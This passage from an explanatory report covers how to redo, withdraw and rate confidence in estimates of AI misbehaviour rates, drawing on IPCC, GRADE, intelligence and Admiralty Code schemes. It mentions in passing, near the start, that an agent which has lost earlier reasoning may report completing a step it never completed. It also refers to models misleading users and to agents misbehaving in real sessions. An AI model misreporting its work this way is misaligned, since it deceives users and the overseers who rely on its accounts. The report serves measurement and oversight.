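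These faults affected the quality of Claude's work, but the same kinds of change could alter how often a model misleads users. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may well report completing a step it never completed. Testers should include long and interrupted sessions in their fixed prompts and run them in the public version of the product. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use that version.

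Users noticed both episodes early. A rise in complaints is a good reason to take an extra sample immediately, though it doesn't measure a rate and has the same weaknesses as a rise in posted incidents.

### When to redo an estimate and when to withdraw it

Some events should lead to a new measurement whatever the schedule.

| Event | What to redo | What to do with the old figure |
|---|---|---|
| New model, standing instructions or default settings | Run the fixed prompts at once, then sample real use | Keep it, with its date and model version |
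| New product or group of users | Sample the new use | Keep it for the old population only |
| New grader | Regrade the old sample | Replace it with the regraded figure |
| New exclusions | Calculate the rate under both sets of rules | Keep it until a full round exists under the new rules |
| Error in the sample, the grader or the model tested | Everything that the error affected | Correct it or withdraw it |

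The urgency of updating a measurement for a new kind of use depends on how much the new use changes the overall rate. If it makes up a share s of total use and its rate is k times the old rate, the overall rate becomes 1 + s(k − 1) times the old rate. A new product with 2% of use and five times the old rate raises the overall rate by 8%, so the update can wait if the published interval is already 20% wide on each side. At 20% of use, the same product raises the overall rate by 80%, and the old figure no longer describes the service.

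Outsiders also need to measure on a regular schedule, because companies don't announce every change. GPT-5's scores reversed within two months, and the faults in Claude lasted for days or weeks. A reasonable schedule would be to run fixed prompts daily or weekly, and to take a full sample of real use every month or two and after each major release.

Age alone is no reason to withdraw an estimate that was right for the period it covered. But people should stop quoting it as current once the model has left the product or the users have clearly changed. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.07% of weekly users is now historical.

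An estimate should be withdrawn when it was wrong for the period it covered and nobody can correct it. If a company checks a random sample of its flags and finds that half were false, it can halve the published rate. If it has reason to doubt the flags but has deleted the conversations, it should withdraw the rate. A rate should also be withdrawn if the test went through a reseller that turns out to have supplied a different model, since nobody can then say which model the rate describes.

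When a result can be corrected, the original should stay visible beside the corrected version. Williams and colleagues did this by reporting their main test both with and without the rate they had entered wrongly.

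## How should confidence in an estimate be rated?

The Claude study's rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential has a narrow confidence interval, but its screen probably missed some cases, and correcting for them would move the rate outside that interval. Readers therefore also need a confidence rating, a graded judgement of how far they can trust the estimate given all known sources of error.

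### Four schemes from other fields

| Scheme | What the rating refers to | Who assigns it | What happens when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Confidence: whether a finding is valid. Likelihood: how probable an outcome is | The scientists writing the chapter | They can describe a range of views or record low agreement |
| GRADE (medicine) | Whether the true value lies in a stated range or on one side of a threshold | Reviewers, often two working separately | They reach a consensus or ask a third reviewer |
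| ICD 203 (US intelligence) | Likelihood: how probable an event is. Confidence: how good the basis for the judgement is | Analysts | Agencies tell readers about significant differences |
| Admiralty Code (defence and security) | The reliability of the source and the credibility of the information | Whoever evaluates the information | The code has no symbol for it |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates confidence separately from likelihood, following Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how strong the evidence is and how much it agrees. It is not a probability. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Under this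 scheme, authors shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows.

Under the guidance, scientists should also state a finding only as precisely as their knowledge allows. They may know only the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, or a range, and they should give a probability only when the evidence supports one. A replay of WildChat gives roughly an order of magnitude, and the Claude study gives a range. The posted incidents don't establish even whether the rate of misbehaviour rose or fell. For such cases, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise describing the evidence and assigning no confidence level.

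Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate confidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) applies it to event rates, such as the share of stroke patients who have another stroke. When the question is whether a treatment works, observational studies start at low, because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. A rate involves no such comparison, so observational studies of rates start at high. They can be better than trials, which often exclude frail or complicated patients. In one review of people taking blood thinners, small and medium-sized trials gave a typical bleeding rate about a third lower than large observational studies did.

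Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

- risk of bias: the sample doesn't represent the population studied, or the measurement is faulty
- indirectness: the study measured a different population or outcome from the one in the claim
- inconsistency: studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- imprecision: the confidence interval includes values that would lead to different decisions
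- publication bias: the results that people published differ from those they didn't

Raters can raise their confidence in an estimate when the effect is very large or when estimates follow a clear pattern. For example, only one study measured stroke recurrence at two years, but its result was more believable because it fell close to the trend from the other studies.

Reviewers don't all start at the same level when they rate confidence in a prevalence estimate. The plan for *Prevalence of sexually transmitted infections among pregnant migrant and refugee women* notes that no formal GRADE guidance is dedicated to reviews of prevalence, and starts at low. *Double Burden of Malnutrition Prevalence in Pregnant Women* starts at high. The first team justifies its choice by saying that observational sampling is the right design for estimating prevalence, which seems a better argument for starting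 at high. This choice alone could put ratings of identical evidence two levels apart, so reviewers should report the starting level with the rating.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). It sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence is a separate rating of the evidence and logic behind a judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They should also state their main assumptions and, where appropriate, say what new evidence would change their minds.

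The Admiralty Code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s, gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for its own credibility. Letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for unknown. Numbers run from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for unknown. A stranger's post on X with a working link to the chat might receive F2. Rating the source separately from the information is useful for AI evidence because a company can be a reliable source about its own sampling and still publish a rate from a grader that hardly anyone has checked.

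### How AI companies state their confidence

AI companies tend to use prose to express their confidence in the estimates they publish. Sheahan and Carroll call WildChat a "loose but useful proxy" for private data. Sharma and colleagues say they are unsure why disempowerment potential rose among rated chats, and OpenAI warned that its mental-health figures might change materially. These statements are candid, but readers can't tell from them which estimate deserves the most trust.

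Some of this prose follows the better practices of the formal schemes. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why WildChat and Petri rank models alike, and say they don't know which is right. ICD 203 calls for the same kind of comparison. Sheahan and Carroll also publish the size of their past forecasting errors, which is more informative than a word such as "moderate". The CLTR study does use a nine-point scale, but it rates individual posts, much like the number in the Admiralty Code, rather than confidence in the trend.

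### State the claim before rating it

GRADE's developers used to define certainty as confidence that an estimate is correct. In *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017) replaced this with certainty that the true value lies in a chosen range or beyond a chosen threshold. They distinguish the confidence interval from the "certainty range", which contains the values that remain believable after considering every kind of error. When there are serious concerns about bias, the certainty range is wider than the confidence interval, shifted from it, or both, although its exact shape is hard to determine.

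*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rating depends on the claim being rated. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If reviewers decide that preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 is enough to matter, they don't lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval is above that threshold. If they set the threshold at 10, they lower the rating because part of the interval is below it.

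The next table applies GRADE's five reasons for lowering confidence to three estimates, which all start with a rating of high. Each minus sign lowers the rating by one level. The deductions are judgements, and another rater could reasonably change some of them.

| | Claude, one week | WildChat forecast | Posted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.05–0.1% of consumer chats that week had severe reality distortion potential | For ordinary chat failures, an OpenAI model's measured rate is within three times the forecast either way | Agents misbehaved in a larger share of sessions in March 2026 than in October 2025 |
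| Risk of bias | − − One person checked 50 chats, and nobody checked those the screen dropped | None: researchers compared forecasts with measured rates | − − Users choose what to post, and their habits may have changed |
| Indirectness | None | − The chats date from 2023–24 and come from another website | − The study counts posts, not sessions |
| Inconsistency | Only one study | − Errors vary widely between behaviours | None deducted |
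| Imprecision | None | None for common behaviours | None |
| Publication bias | None deducted | None deducted | Already counted under bias |
| Rating | Low | Low | Very low |

Iorio and colleagues treat a sample that misrepresents its own population as biased, and a sound sample of a population other than the one being estimated as indirect evidence. Posts on X are a biased sample of agent sessions. The Claude sample is a sound sample of consumer chats, so it is indirect evidence only when applied to business use. A rater should deduct for each flaw only once, whether it is classed as bias or indirectness.

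The WildChat forecast closely resembles medical rates that researchers estimate with a model instead of a direct count. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* rates such estimates on the credibility of the model and the quality of its input data. By those criteria, the replay method is fairly credible because OpenAI has tested it against real use, but the old conversations are weaker as data. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured rates, which is enough to separate common failures from rare ones but not to give much confidence in any single figure.

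Publication bias is harder to judge. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises suspecting it when the evidence consists of small studies with industry funding. The Claude and WildChat studies are large, but in each a company measured its own products and decided to publish. Outsiders don't know how many similar measurements companies have kept private. This hardly affects a claim about one week of Claude chats, but it would be a strong reason to lower the rating of any claim about chatbots in general.

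Under GRADE, a large effect can raise the confidence rating when bias is unlikely to explain all of it. The fivefold rise in posted incidents is large, but the growing use of agents and a change in posting habits could explain all of it, so its size doesn't justify a higher rating.

### The same data can support one claim and not another

The Claude data support some claims much better than others. The middle column of this table gives the error that would make each claim false.

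| Claim from the Claude data | What would make it false | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential occurs in real Claude chats | All of the roughly 1,140 severe grades are wrong | High |
| It occurs in fewer than 1 in 200 consumer chats | The process misses more than 85% of cases, even if every flag is correct | Moderate |
| It occurs in 0.05–0.1% of consumer chats | More than a third of the flags are wrong and no cases are missed, or about a quarter of cases are missed and no flags are wrong | Low |
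| The same range holds for all use of Claude today | Any of the above errors, or a different rate in newer models, business use or the API | Very low |

One grader of AI agents caught only about a fifth of known faults, so missing 85% of cases is plausible. The second claim therefore gets a moderate rating instead of a high one. To raise the rating of the third claim, several people would need to read a few hundred of the severe grades and tens of thousands of the conversations that the screen dropped.

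*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from the Covid-19 pandemic that resembles the fourth claim. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths. The omicron variant then replaced the earlier virus, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less well. Without any new trials, an expert panel decided that the old ones were now only very indirect evidence and recommended against the drugs. The trial results were still correct for the earlier virus. Likewise, a good measurement of an AI model can become weak evidence once the company replaces the model, even before anyone has measured the new one.

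The other two estimates also support some claims better than the claims in the table. WildChat forecasts deserve more confidence if the claim is only that the measured rate is within a factor of about 11 of the forecast, since 95% of past forecasts were that close. They deserve less confidence if the claim is about coding agents or another company's models. Readers can have high confidence that posts about misbehaving agents became more common, but only very low confidence that agents misbehave more often.

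### Do readers understand the ratings?

One objection to verbal ratings is that people interpret the same words differently. *Medium confusion*, a commentary published by Future Earth, criticizes an IPCC summary for using likelihood terms without their numbers, although research has found that readers translate such terms into a wide range of probabilities. In a study published in 2014 by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, members of the public in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers' interpretations came closer to the intended meaning.

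Printing numbers is therefore a good remedy for likelihood terms. By 1976, according to the CIA, US defence intelligence had tried something similar by putting percentages into two of its main product lines, but it later dropped the experiment. This remedy isn't currently available for confidence levels, because none of these schemes gives "moderate confidence" an official number. A company could supply one by saying how often it expects estimates with that rating to prove correct.

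Another objection is that a rating doesn't show the reasons behind it. "Low confidence" could mean that the grader is poor or that half the users are hidden, and these problems need different solutions. The IPCC therefore uses what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a written explanation of how the authors judged the evidence. GRADE's list of deductions serves the same purpose in less space. But requiring reasons doesn't ensure that everyone uses the same criteria. In a critique written around 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that US agencies mostly agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them. Some considered only the quality of sources, while others also counted assumptions or the difficulty of the question. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports similar criticism of the IPCC, whose authors applied their framework inconsistently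 and whose scales remained hard to tell apart.

Raters may also be too sure of themselves. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from misunderstanding how a system works, and that groups converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down a rating before the group discussion. When a group rates AI estimates, it would help if some members worked outside the company and had not built the grader.

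Raters seem to favor middle levels of confidence, which could suggest that they are too cautious. But how often they use each level can't show whether they are too cautious or too confident, because that depends on how often they turn out to be right. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) reports that the IPCC's average confidence was medium, and that the categories of greatest certainty always made up less than 8% of statements. The National Intelligence University found that US intelligence appeared to default to "moderate". Users of the Admiralty Code reportedly give most sources a B2, which sounds positive but commits them to little.

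### Scoring the ratings

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three ways intelligence services have judged their analysis: whether it followed the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it influenced a decision. None is perfect, but accuracy is the most useful for judging estimates of how often AI systems behave in a given way, because companies can often measure the same rate again with better methods.

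A company can test a confidence rating only if it says in advance what the rating implies. Suppose "moderate" means that a better measurement will fall within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate 70% of the time. About 14 out of 20 such estimates should then hold up. If ten or fewer do, the rater was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated rater would get a result that low just under 5% of the time. The test is weak, because a rater whose estimates hold up only half the time would fail it in only about 59% of cases. Estimates that share a grader also tend to be wrong together, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

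A score can reward raters for distinguishing strong estimates from weak ones. For each estimate, let f be the stated probability that it will hold up, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is the average of

(f − o)²

and lower is better. Suppose 60% of a company's estimates hold up. A rater who always says 90% scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. One who always says 60% scores 0.24, which is better but doesn't help anyone decide which estimates to trust. A third rater gives 90% to half of the estimates and 30% to the other half, and both figures prove right. That rater scores 0.15. The Brier score therefore penalises overconfidence as well as the habit of calling everything moderate.

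A range based on past errors can also replace the verbal rating. For WildChat, 95% of past forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less, so a new forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies would have a range of roughly 2 to 220. This range is wide, but it includes the effects of old conversations and unusual users, which a confidence interval leaves out. However, five models and 19 behaviours give at most 95 forecasts, so the 95% figure depends on about five misses. A new kind of model could also produce larger errors.

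The later measurement has to be better than the first at measuring whatever the rating is about. OpenAI's comparisons can test a rating of how well a forecast predicts flags, but only careful human grading can test a rating of how well the flags match real cases. The later measurement also has to cover the same period and population, or a real change in behaviour will be mistaken for an error in the rating. Anthropic could have tested a rating of its December estimate by having people grade more of that week's conversations, but its privacy rules limit who may read them and how long the company keeps them.

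Some confidence ratings can't be scored because no better measurement will ever be made. A rating of the rise in misbehaviour is one example, since nobody is likely to reconstruct how many agent sessions took place in October 2025. Reviewers can still check whether the raters followed their own rules, as ODNI requires US agencies to do regularly. They can also give the same evidence to a second team without showing it the first team's rating. If one team rates confidence "moderate" and the other "very low", readers should see both ratings and the reasons for the difference.
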